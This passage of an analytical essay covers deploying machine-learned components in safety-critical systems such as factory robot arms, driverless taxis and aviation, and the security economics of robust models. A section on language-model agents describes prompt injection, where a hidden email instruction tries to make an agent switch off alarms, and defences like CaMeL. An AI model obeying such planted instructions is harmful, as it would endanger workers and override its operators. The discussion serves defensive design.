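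Hidden failures are a particular danger to such pairs. A dead light curtain looks much like a working one, and every approach after it fails is unprotected. Testing the curtain each morning limits the unprotected approaches to at most about 100, whereas a yearly test could allow 36,500. In August 2024, the FAA (2024) issued a rule requiring manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures, either of which could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The rule also made the necessary maintenance checks part of the aircraft's official limitations.

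### Why a second detector helps less than it seems

A factory that already has a camera may prefer to buy a second detector instead of a curtain, because the two detectors together look better. If each misses 1 approach in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same approach once in 100 million, or about once in 2,700 years at 100 approaches a day.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against this multiplication. Write *p* for each detector's miss rate and *β* for the share of its misses that have a cause common to both, such as a raincoat that neither has learned to recognise. The chance that both miss is roughly

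*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 10^−4, the first term dominates even when *β* is small.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that both miss | At 100 approaches a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^−8 | Once in about 2,700 years |
| 1% | About 10^−6 | Once in about 27 years |
| 10% | About 10^−5 | Once in about 2.7 years |
| All | 10^−4 | Once in 100 days |

An attacker looks for inputs that fool both detectors, so the last row can apply to an attack even when the average *β* is low.

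The engineers can try to reduce *β* by making the detectors different. Thys and colleagues' printed patch worked poorly against detectors of another design, which is mildly encouraging. A different kind of sensor should help more, because a coat that confuses an ordinary camera may not confuse a thermal camera. Evtimov and colleagues expected such combinations to make attacks harder. But the managers would still have to show that *β* is small, and testing long enough to support a joint miss rate of one in a million would take 82 years at this factory.

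In a 2022 proposal, the FAA rightly put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that failures are independent. It defined a single failure to include any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent of one another. Under that definition, two detectors that miss the same raincoat count as a single failure unless someone shows that the misses were independent.

Connecting models in series can be worse than running them side by side. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues attacked, the weakness often lay in the ordinary code that combined the models' outputs, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed it. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next processed data it was not designed to handle.

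### Roads, where the guard has to see

The light curtain can treat every object as a person because the arm never needs to move while something is in the way. A car has to keep moving within a metre or two of people, lamp posts and other cars, so a guard that stopped it whenever something was near would make it unusable. The guard must instead tell a child about to step off the kerb from a child waiting at a bus stop, and only learned components do this at all well.

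Bloomfield and Rushby accept the difficulty and concede that such systems need some of both approaches. Engineers can still shrink the part of the safety argument that depends on perception.

Designers can check a self-driving car's driving with ordinary calculations. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calculates every position the car could reach in a short time. If that region overlaps an obstacle, or a region that another vehicle could reach, a controller designed to avoid collisions takes over from the complex controller that normally drives. This protects against reckless steering, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian the perception system has missed, because the calculation will show a clear road. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace this problem to the model of its surroundings that the car acts on. Learned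 components build that model, and they argue that from the dependability perspective nobody can assure its accuracy.

Engineers can also restrict the car to certain conditions, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning and a clock can enforce the limits on place and time of day. Recognising fog probably takes a camera and another learned component, and the National Academies point out that errors in such a component then threaten the safety of the whole system.

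The car can also be designed to drive cautiously when it is uncertain. If it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and try again from closer. This helps only when the system detects its uncertainty. Networks tend to learn only the features they need to tell their training examples apart, so an object that differs from those examples in other ways may not register as unfamiliar.

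The guard may itself be a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for such checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable, which again raises the question of how to demonstrate reliability. The National Academies say that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that designers must allow for this, but they also call for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy in all their operating conditions. That seems right for cars, because a better design can reduce the number of ways a perception error kills somebody, but whoever approves the car will still be relying on perception to some extent.

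### Language-model agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending emails or changing a machine's settings. Bloomfield and Rushby think that no system built around a language model, including an agent, can be dependable without some external checking. They expect much of the checking to need more AI, since people often can't specify what a correct answer is. Some tasks are easier to check, though, and ordinary software can do much to counter prompt injection.

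CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that hidden instructions will sometimes fool the model, so it limits what those instructions can achieve. Suppose a supervisor tells the factory's agent to set the arm to the speed given in today's emailed work order. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. One model reads the supervisor's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the order, find the speed in it, set the arm to that speed.
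2. A second model reads the email and returns the speed. It can't use any tools, so a hidden instruction to switch off the alarms gives it nothing to switch them off with.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin. The speed carries a label saying that it came from an email by a particular sender.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It might accept a speed only from the planning office, and ask the supervisor about any other.

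The first model wrote the program without seeing the email, so the email can't add a step. The protection therefore doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, a defence that adaptive attackers have often defeated.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a separate analysis of the design, compares it with sandboxing, in which the operating system confines a program to certain resources. A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't stop it from emailing confidential data to a thief, but CaMeL can, because it checks where each message's contents came from. The paper also finds weaknesses in CaMeL's interpreter. The programs are written in a restricted form of Python, a general-purpose language, and some inherited features make it hard to work out in advance where data may flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

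CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. The email can't make the agent do something new, but it can still contain a false speed. If the planning office's account has been hijacked, the label will be correct but the speed may be dangerous. The limiter in the motor drive blocks dangerous speeds, as long as the agent can't change the limit.

This design is less flexible. "Do whatever the planning office asks in its email" is a reasonable instruction for an assistant, but no model can write the program for it without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, the supervisor will face constant requests for approval and may begin to grant them without reading them.

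### Faulty guards, false stops and bypasses

A guard can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if its safety controller and decision module run correctly, and that the original design protected only against faults in the complex controller. If all three share a computer and the complex controller crashes it, even a perfect switching rule cannot help. Putting the guard on separate hardware keeps it running after such a crash. Engineers know how to look for the remaining faults, since a guard is small and has a written specification. This argument is much weaker when the guard needs its own learned perception.

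False stops are a more common complaint. Suppose falling scrap trips the curtain four times a day and each restart takes three minutes. The factory loses 12 minutes a day, or 73 hours a year. The managers can measure this loss within a week and decide whether to accept it, whereas measuring the detector's misses would take years. They can also reduce it, for example by fitting a chute that keeps scrap away from the beams. False stops are a more serious problem on a motorway, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Before choosing a more cautious setting, its designers have to weigh the crashes it would cause against those it would prevent.

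The worker on piece rates who found a jacket that fooled the detector may also find a way round the curtain. Wiring the arm to run only while it receives a signal from the curtain makes this harder, because unplugging the curtain then stops the arm and he has to fake the signal. If the controller also won't start the shift until someone passes a test rod through the beams, the test will expose a fake signal left in place overnight. He can still remove it for the test and put it back afterwards, so the list of assumptions has to include "nobody has bypassed the curtain". The managers can make that more likely to be true by not docking his pay for the stoppages.

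## Deciding whether to deploy in a safety-critical system

The managers now have a design that uses the light curtain and its morning test, but someone still has to approve removing the fence. That person needs a safety argument, a chain of claims and evidence for why the system is safe enough. Engineers call it a safety case when they write it out in full for a regulator or client. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires makers to back every safety claim with evidence and explain how the evidence supports it.

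A safety case can run to hundreds of pages even if its writers never tried to break it. Someone with the security mindset would instead write it roughly as follows.

1. Write down the claim that matters, such as "the arm will not hit anybody", and the reasons for believing it, each as a statement of fact that somebody could check.
2. Mark every statement that concerns the learned component, including what inputs it will receive, what retraining will do to it and who will catch its mistakes.
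3. Suppose that each marked statement is false, and follow the consequences until either somebody gets hurt or another part of the system prevents it.
4. Where somebody gets hurt, look for a design in which they would not.
5. For each statement that no redesign can remove, work out what evidence would justify relying on it, and whether anyone can collect that evidence before deployment.
6. Choose whether to deploy the component, deploy it behind a guard, deploy it in a restricted role or leave it out.

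If an assumption has probability *q* of failing in a given year, and *h* people get hurt when it fails, it adds an expected *qh* injuries a year. Redesign lowers *h*, while evidence lowers the highest value of *q* that a reasonable person could still believe, without changing *q* itself. Engineers should try redesign first because they can often work out *h* from a drawing, and if they reduce it to zero, they don't need to know *q*. For a learned component, the 3/*n* bound still leaves fairly high values of *q* believable.

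Supposing that an assumption is false means supposing that the component gives the worst output at the worst moment. Supposing only that a detector occasionally misses someone is too mild, because it may miss the same worker every time he walks in wearing a particular raincoat.

The list of assumptions may be incomplete, since people leave out the ones they don't notice. The National Academies suggest having several teams write a system's requirements independently, and treat good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are sound. The same method works for assumptions, and it also gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Say one team lists 20 assumptions, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent. If its 15 are also 60 percent of all the assumptions, the total is 25. The two teams found 23 between them,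 so about two are missing. This is probably an underestimate, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

### The arm

For the arm, most of the work is already done, and the list now looks something like this.

| Assumption | If it is false | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| The camera sends fresh pictures | The detector sees an empty floor from a minute ago | The arm moves only while fresh pictures arrive |
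| The detector finds everybody who approaches | The arm keeps moving towards a worker | The light curtain cuts the power |
| Retraining never makes the detector worse | The same | The same, since the curtain ignores the detector |
| The curtain works | Only the detector protects the worker | Staff test the curtain every morning |
| Whoever presses reset has checked for people inside | The arm starts up beside somebody | A pressure mat keeps the power off |
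| Nobody has bypassed the curtain | Only the detector protects the worker | Staff pass a test rod through the beams, and managers don't dock pay for stoppages |

Suppose the managers will tolerate one injury in a thousand years from the arm failing to stop for someone who walks in. People walk in 36,500 times a year, and one miss in fifty injures somebody. If the detector worked alone, its miss rate would have to be below

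0.001 / (36,500 × 0.02) ≈ 1.4 × 10^−6

By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 2.2 million approaches without a miss, or 60 years at this factory.

With the curtain added, the system meets the target even if the detector misses everybody. On the figures used earlier, the curtain fails dangerously about once in 1,140 years. When it does, on average 50 people walk in before the next morning's test finds the fault, and one of them gets hurt. That makes about one injury in 1,140 years. The managers can therefore sign without knowing the detector's miss rate, provided the entries about the reset button and the bypass are also correct.

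The result raises the question of whether the factory needs the detector. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from six other countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, advises operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to a newer, more complex one. The detector's only remaining job is to park the arm gently before a worker reaches the curtain, which occasionally saves a part from being scrapped. If the parts are cheap, the factory may do better to take down the fence, install the curtain and leave the detector out.

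### A driverless taxi

The National Academies observe that an industrial robot's environment can be reasonably predictable, while a self-driving vehicle's is much less so. They describe a method that starts with a catalogue of the situations the vehicle has to handle, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. Each entry can specify the weather, parked cars and cyclists, and the catalogue should also cover any attacks the vehicle has to withstand.

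Take the claim "the taxi will not hit a pedestrian". It depends on at least these assumptions:

- The taxi detects every pedestrian in time to stop.
- It predicts roughly where each of them will walk.
- It notices when it meets something unlike its training examples.
- It notices when the weather or the road is outside the conditions it was built for.
- The remote staff who answer its questions answer correctly.

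If the taxi fails to detect a pedestrian at 30 miles an hour, there may be nothing else to prevent a collision. Redesign helps somewhat. At 20 miles an hour, the taxi has 44 percent of the kinetic energy it has at 30, so it stops sooner and hits less hard. Its makers can also add a different kind of sensor, or keep it off roads where people tend to step out between parked cars. But a taxi has to drive past people, so *h* never gets to zero.

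The makers therefore need better evidence than an overall score, and the National Academies describe several ways to get it. A separate team can measure the error rate within each situation in the catalogue, so that good results on empty motorways don't hide bad ones at crossings. Training can penalise errors more heavily in the situations where they do most harm. Engineers can change the background of a picture to see whether the detector's answer changes, which would show that it has learned a shortcut. When the taxi's software predicts a set of places a pedestrian may go next with 99 percent confidence, they can check whether the pedestrian goes to one of them 99 percent of the time.

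The assumption about unfamiliar objects is harder to support. The makers can leave some kinds of object out of training, count how often the system flags them as unfamiliar, and see how the count improves as they train on more kinds. But the count is evidence about future surprises only if the omitted objects resemble the ones the system will eventually encounter on the streets. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. So the procedure reaches an assumption that no redesign removes and no test can settle in advance, and somebody could die if it is false.

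One option is to restrict the system's role and keep a human driver. This replaces an assumption about the software with the assumption that the driver will notice its mistakes and react. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 27 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to look up and brake. CISA warns that people who rely on AI lose awareness and manual skill, and that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can get out of hand before the operators know about it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) made a similar point about aircraft in September, when it told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A restricted role makes a system safer only if somebody has checked that the person can realistically do what the role requires of them.

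The other option is to deploy in stages, each small enough that an unexpected failure does limited harm and large enough to provide the evidence needed to justify the next. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. With those rates as a benchmark, the makers could put a few taxis on the road for a million miles and agree to stop at the third injury.

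| If the taxi is | Injuries expected in a full million miles | Deaths expected in a full million miles | Chance that it completes the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As dangerous as a human driver | 0.77 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Twice as dangerous | 1.5 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Ten times as dangerous | 7.7 | 0.11 | 2% |

The rule quickly catches a taxi that is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. Such a taxi will reach its third injury after about 390,000 miles on average, and has about a 1 in 25 chance of having killed somebody by then. But the rule passes a taxi that is twice as dangerous four times out of five, so the makers need a larger second stage before they can claim that their taxi is as safe as a human driver. All this assumes that deaths rise and fall with injuries, which may not hold for a machine. The trial also puts some risk on people in the first city who never volunteered for it.

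The best answer for the taxi is therefore to deploy it within limits and widen them as evidence comes in. Its makers have to complete their safety argument on public roads, whereas the arm's managers can finish theirs before anybody walks through the gap in the fence.

### What official bodies have decided

None of the official bodies that have recently published positions forbids learned components in safety-critical systems, and none treats a good test score as enough to justify deploying one. They disagree mainly about whether a learned component could ever be trusted the way a relay is.

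EASA has gone furthest towards a route to approval. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The agency sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
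- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 acts automatically under a person's oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

The proposal prepares the industry for requirements on Levels 1 and 2, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The FAA was in the group that helped develop the proposal, along with Boeing, Thales, Amazon and others.

These are still proposals. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation was due to close in February 2026 and that EASA planned a second proposal for later that year. EASA's list of its recent work for the September conference did not include the second proposal. In June, EASA also released further draft guidance, which it describes as covering Level 3 and additional techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.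 Applicants don't have to wait for this work to finish, since EASA has applied its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. For example, an AI tool may need no qualification if an organisation fully and independently verifies everything the tool produces. If people use the output in safety-related work without checking it, they need to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, the arm's managers could ignore the detector's miss rate once they had the curtain.

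The principle doesn't explain where the evidence for very heavy reliance would come from. EASA's September paper gives authorities good questions to ask an applicant, such as what the system should not be used for and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, but it doesn't set a standard for approval. The first approvals may avoid this problem. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them to cover systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Like automatic braking in a car, such a system backs up people who are already doing the job, so its misses do little harm unless the pilots have come to depend on it.

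CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can make up plausible but false information that an operator might act on. Their guidance is voluntary, and they are much more permissive about older kinds of machine learning. One table in the guidance lists keeping a machine in a known safe state as a possible task for small predictive models in local controllers. The agencies want any process that uses AI to have a mechanism for reverting to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold.

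Their worked example is a fictional plant that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with the goal of cutting downtime by 25 percent. The only risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early. An engineer following the procedure above would add at least the risk that the AI reports a generator is healthy, so technicians skip an inspection and the generator fails. She would keep the inspections until the plant had good evidence that it could do without them. The agencies do warn about this kind of dependency elsewhere.

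They also ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If the generator develops a real fault every three years and the model raises one false alarm a month, the technicians will investigate 36 false alarms for every real fault, and they may well be responding more slowly by the time a real fault occurs.

On language models that can act, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers eventually fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database can never treat the text as a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix, because a language model only predicts the next fragment of text and has no inherent way to tell an instruction from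 data. Designers can make an attack less likely and less harmful, but if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

He also says that, to work out that risk, the designer should assume an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and ask what the worst result would be. For the factory's agent, which reads emailed work orders, that means asking whether the managers would let a stranger set the arm's speed. David C likes a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that reads mail from outside the company would then have no more control over the arm than the senders have. It would also be much less useful, and many companies will be tempted to make exceptions.

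The National Academies, an advisory body, judge that today's learned components aren't yet good enough for safety-critical work. The statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in every condition they may meet. The Academies present this as a reason for research into better components.

| Body | Status of its document | Position on relying on a learned component |
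|---|---|---|
| EASA | Proposed rules and draft guidance | Acceptable with evidence that matches the risk and the degree of reliance |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions, and all AI needs a fallback |
| David C, NCSC | Signed advice | Language models may be unsuitable where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection |
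| National Academies | Advisory report | Current components fall short and need redesign |

Some of the disagreement arises because these bodies are looking at different components. EASA's first proposal mostly concerns systems that assist or work with trained professionals, while David C writes about models that read text from strangers, who may be trying to make them fail. Delseny and colleagues left cybersecurity out of the scope of their 2021 work on certification, so they could treat safety separately from deliberate attacks, but EASA now says authorities should also ask about cyber threats.

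Their agreement is also not fully independent. The NCSC is one of the agencies behind the CISA guidance, and the American aviation regulator helped with the European proposal. Like two detectors, two bodies that share staff and drafts can miss the same problems.

The main disagreement is about whether the shortfall is temporary. The National Academies hope that research will produce components with verified accuracy, and EASA is already preparing for aircraft operations with nobody supervising in real time. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. They could all be right, because a detector with a fixed task is very different from a language model that reads strangers' email. A factory or carmaker still has to base its decision on the components it can buy now.

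### Security-critical and safety-critical settings

Some of the researchers who attacked KataGo gave different advice for deploying AI in settings with and without an adversary. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (FAR AI, 2023), Gleave, McLean and colleagues called it "unwise" for now to deploy AI in any security-critical setting, because even the most capable systems are vulnerable to many kinds of attack. For safety-critical settings, they asked only for "serious caution". They worried that a seemingly capable system in such a setting may have learned something fragile, and may fail unpredictably when the world differs from its training.

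It makes sense to treat accidental failures and deliberate attacks differently, because an attacker can exploit a weakness that would seldom cause trouble by chance. The big rings of stones that defeat KataGo rarely occur in games between people, so someone who only wants a strong practice partner might never see the problem, but an attacker can build a ring in every game. Suppose the arm's detector has a weakness that one approach in a million would trigger by chance. With 36,500 approaches a year, that should happen about once in 27 years, but a saboteur who knows about the weakness can trigger it right away.

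An attacker may not need access to the system he wants to defeat. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, then tested it on two other superhuman Go programs without further training. It beat one in 6 percent of games and the other in 4 percent, whereas the best human players would struggle to win 1 percent. People who learned the method then used it against other strong programs.

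Advice to forbid learned components in security-critical settings but permit them with caution in safety-critical ones draws the line in the wrong place. Many safety-critical systems are also open to attack. For example, anyone can print an image designed to fool a driverless taxi and hold it in front of one. The advice also ignores how bad a failure would be. It would forbid a learned filter that catches some malicious email, but permit, with caution, a detector that is workers' only protection from a press. If the company keeps its other defences, the filter helps, and an attacker who beats it leaves the company no worse off than before. The detector could fail and let a worker be killed even if nobody attacks it.

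The more important question is whether the system stays safe when the component gives its worst answer. If it does, as with the email filter or the arm behind its curtain, deployment can be reasonable even when there are attackers. If it doesn't, engineers must estimate how often the worst answer will occur, and Gleave and colleagues are right that an attacker makes that estimate much worse. Engineers can at least try to measure how often accidents happen, but the frequency of attacks depends on the attacker's motives, which testing can't measure.

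### The argument from human error

People who want faster deployment have a serious objection. Human drivers kill people every day. If a learned driver kills fewer, leaving the driving to humans results in more deaths, and a regulator who holds out for a better safety case is responsible for those deaths too.

Delaying the deployment of a safer system can lead to many deaths. American drivers would cause about 109 deaths over 10 billion miles of driving a year. If a learned driver were 20 percent safer, a hypothetical figure, each year of delay would mean about 22 more deaths over those miles. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people the car would have saved, whereas a death caused by a driverless taxi will be reported in the news.

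The argument that people fail at the task certainly holds for driving, but it doesn't hold everywhere. The arm's detector would replace a fence, not a tired or distracted person, so the argument gives the managers no reason to hurry. Aviation lies between the two because it is already very safe. EASA accepts that some uses of AI bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not achieve, but insists that AI must not lower the level of safety people expect. The same principle sets a much lower bar for roads, because they are so much less safe today.

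The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. An average over all drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern equipment. The realistic alternative to a driverless taxi may be a sober professional in a new car with automatic braking, which IIHS estimates cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent. A machine-learned driver that is 20 percent safer than the average driver could well be more dangerous than that alternative. Regulators also have options besides approving or banning the taxi, such as requiring automatic braking in every new car while the taxi's makers collect evidence.

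The claim that the learned driver is safer on average needs the most support. Waymo relied on it when responding to complaints about school buses. A comparison of crash records can be sound, but the human figures have to come from similar roads, hours and weather. They also have to count the same events, because driverless-car companies report every scrape, including the kind that human drivers often leave unreported. An independent study carries more weight than a company's own. A system with an excellent overall record can still be worse than people at a particular task, such as stopping for a school bus.

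Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fleet has driven 100 million miles with 20 injuries and one death, where human drivers would have had 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths. Allowing a 5 percent chance of error at each end, the injuries are consistent with a true rate of 13 to 29 per 100 million miles. Even the top of that range is well below 77, so the fleet's injury rate is clearly lower than that of human drivers. The single death is consistent with a true rate of 0.05 to 4.7, so the fleet's death rate could be about a twentieth of the human rate or about four times as high.

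Fewer injuries are reasonable evidence of fewer deaths, because most of what prevents an injury, such as paying attention, also prevents deaths. Human drivers cause about one death for every 71 reported injuries, but the ratio may be different for a learned driver. It might avoid nearly all the low-speed collisions that distraction causes, yet drive at full speed into something it doesn't recognise, so that its crashes would be rare but unusually deadly. Anyone who uses injuries to estimate deaths should therefore look at the speed and type of the crashes that still happen.

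Even if learned drivers have a better average safety record than human drivers, that record covers only what has happened so far, and learned drivers can fail in a way that people don't. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software and share the same flaw, and a bad update could reach all of them overnight. If a fleet-wide failure that kills 100 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it adds one expected death a year, but there is a 90 percent chance that ten years of records will include no such failure.

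One extra death a year from common failures doesn't cancel the 22 lives saved in the earlier example. A failure with a 1 percent chance of happening each year would have to kill nearly 2,200 people to do that. A single update can also repair a shared flaw in every car, which isn't possible with human drivers. So the possibility of common failures is a reason to release updates to a few cars first and to keep a way of stopping the whole fleet. It is a reason to refuse deployment only if somebody can describe a plausible failure on the scale of 2,200 deaths.

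An attack is the most likely cause of a failure across many self-driving cars at once. An intruder who could send commands to every car might kill thousands, and the crash record contains no information about the chance of this because no such attack has happened yet. People can also attack human drivers, for instance by dropping bricks from a bridge, but only one car at a time. The makers can address much of this risk with conventional security and a guard that remote commands can't override. Tricks that target one car, such as a printed sign that it misreads, are less serious in total, though a trick that works on one car will probably work on the rest until the makers fix the flaw.

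A learned driver can reduce total deaths while increasing them for one group. Suppose it cuts deaths among people in cars from 60 to 30 a year but raises deaths among pedestrians from 40 to 50. The total falls from 100 to 80, so somebody who counts only lives should accept the change. A road worker whose reflective strips hide him from the new cars might object that he is being put in danger to make other people safer, and that nobody asked him. The present system is unfair to pedestrians too, so the objection can't be that everybody must face equal risk. A more modest demand is that deployment should leave no identifiable group in much greater danger than before, and that the makers should publish separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and road workers. Smaller groups have fewer crashes, so establishing each of these results takes more miles of driving.

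Human error is therefore a good argument against keeping driverless cars off the road until their makers have proved them safe, because that proof would take hundreds of millions of miles and people would go on dying in the meantime. It also supports starting the trial early and judging it by injuries until there are enough miles to count deaths. The makers still need to list their assumptions, because that is how they would find out that an update can reach every car overnight. They should also decide in advance what result will take the cars off the road, as CISA advises for factories and power plants, and leave the decision to withdraw them to somebody who wouldn't lose money by it.

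## Whether the same demands make sense where no lives depend on the system

Suppose the factory installs a second copy of its person-detector above the canteen queue so that the cooks know how much food to make. If the detector misses a man in a raincoat, they may make one portion too few. The managers can reasonably install it after a week's trial, and a safety case would waste the company's money.

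Many learned components are more like the canteen counter's than the arm's. They sort email, rank search results or flag odd card payments, and when they go wrong, somebody loses time or money. Some researchers and security professionals think that demands suited to the arm make little sense for such systems. They are partly right, but their objections apply to some of the demands much better than to others.

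### The price of a robust model

The most expensive demand is that the learned component itself withstand attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) argues that most companies shouldn't pay for this. It compares an ordinary model with a robust one, which an attacker can't easily fool. In the comparison, *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* is the accuracy the company gives up by choosing the robust model. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ.

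Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one does no worse on attacks than on anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good value when

*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacks, and the right side is the harm its extra mistakes do on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the equation reduces to *z* = *Ap*. In their example, the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. Bunzel's comparison of image classifiers found average accuracy losses of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, so a typical robust classifier would fall well short of this target. Training a robust model can also take 100 to more than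 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one.

The two kinds of mistake often don't cost the same, as Raff and colleagues point out. If a bank's model wrongly approves a loan to an ordinary customer, he may return the money, or a court may make him. A fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. With the other figures unchanged, the equation gives these results:

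| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary mistake | Most accuracy worth giving up |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points |
| 10 times as much | 8.7 points |
| 100 times as much | 47.7 points |

At ten times the cost, whether a robust model is the better choice depends on which one the bank can get. At a hundred times, a robust model would be the better choice even if it were wrong more than half the time, although a bank in that position should probably go back to having people approve its loans.

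The share of attacks matters as much as their cost, but companies seldom know that share. Raff and colleagues recommend picking predictions at random and having people check them carefully. By the 3/*n* rule, a bank that checks 3,000 applications and finds no attack can be fairly confident that attacks make up less than 0.1 percent. Even if an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the bank should then give up less than one percentage point of accuracy to defend against attacks. However, the checkers must be able to recognise an attack, and the share can rise quickly once a fraudster finds a trick that works and shares it.

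For most companies, Raff and colleagues would rather change the system around the model. A company can require a credit card from anyone who queries the model, which makes anonymous probing harder. It can retrain the model every quarter, so attacks built against the old version may stop working. They describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Thieves animated stolen photographs to pass the check and collected $77 million. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key to sign with would have been a better defence than a face recogniser that was harder to fool.

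This also fits the security mindset, because payment would no longer depend on the face recogniser being right. Raff and colleagues argue against one way of meeting the demand, and Bloomfield and Rushby reject much the same approach for aircraft and cars. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other companies build on. They also expect attackers to target the models once easier routes are closed, so they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

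### How much protection is worth buying

Changing the system costs money too, and economists have tried to work out when a company should stop spending on security. The best-known answer comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). It uses two classes of formula for how the probability of a breach falls as a company spends more, and in both, each extra dollar lowers that probability by less than the one before. For both classes, the paper shows that the company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would otherwise expect.

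Take a firm with a 40 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million, so that its expected loss is $400,000. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas divides the probability by 1 + *αm*, where *m* is the amount spent and *α* measures how well the money works. If the first $100,000 halves the probability, the figures are:

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
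| Nothing | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | 13.3% | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The firm does best by spending $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss, and accepting a one in five chance of a breach. Spending $300,000 leaves it no better off than spending nothing.

The 37 percent comes from a formula in which every dollar spent removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the expected loss is *E* before any spending, and spending *m* dollars reduces it at rate *k*, the total cost is *Ee*^(−*km*) + *m*. This is lowest when *m* = ln(*kE*)/*k*. As a share of *E*, that is ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), which is never larger than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent.

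The rule fails for protection that does nothing until it is complete. Suppose a redesign would cost the same firm $240,000 and remove the risk entirely, and nothing cheaper would help. The firm should buy it, because it saves $160,000, even though it costs 60 percent of the expected loss. Removing an assumption is often like this. For example, a company gains little by replacing only half of its stored passwords with hashes.

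The rule also counts only the firm's own loss. If a breach would cost its customers another $3 million, the total expected loss is $1.6 million, and the same formula gives a security budget of $300,000 instead of $100,000. A firm that doesn't have to compensate its customers has no financial reason to spend the difference. To apply the rule, a firm also needs to know its chance of a breach, and for attacks on learned components that figure may be little better than a guess.

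Some card fraud is worth tolerating. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's learned filter lets through $500,000 of fraud a month. A stricter setting would stop $300,000 of that but would also block 100,000 more honest payments. If each blocked payment costs the bank $5 in lost fees and phone calls, the stricter setting costs $500,000 to save $300,000. The bank should keep the current setting and refund the victims. It can do so because money, unlike a worker's hand, can be replaced, because a limit on each card caps the loss, and because customers read their statements.

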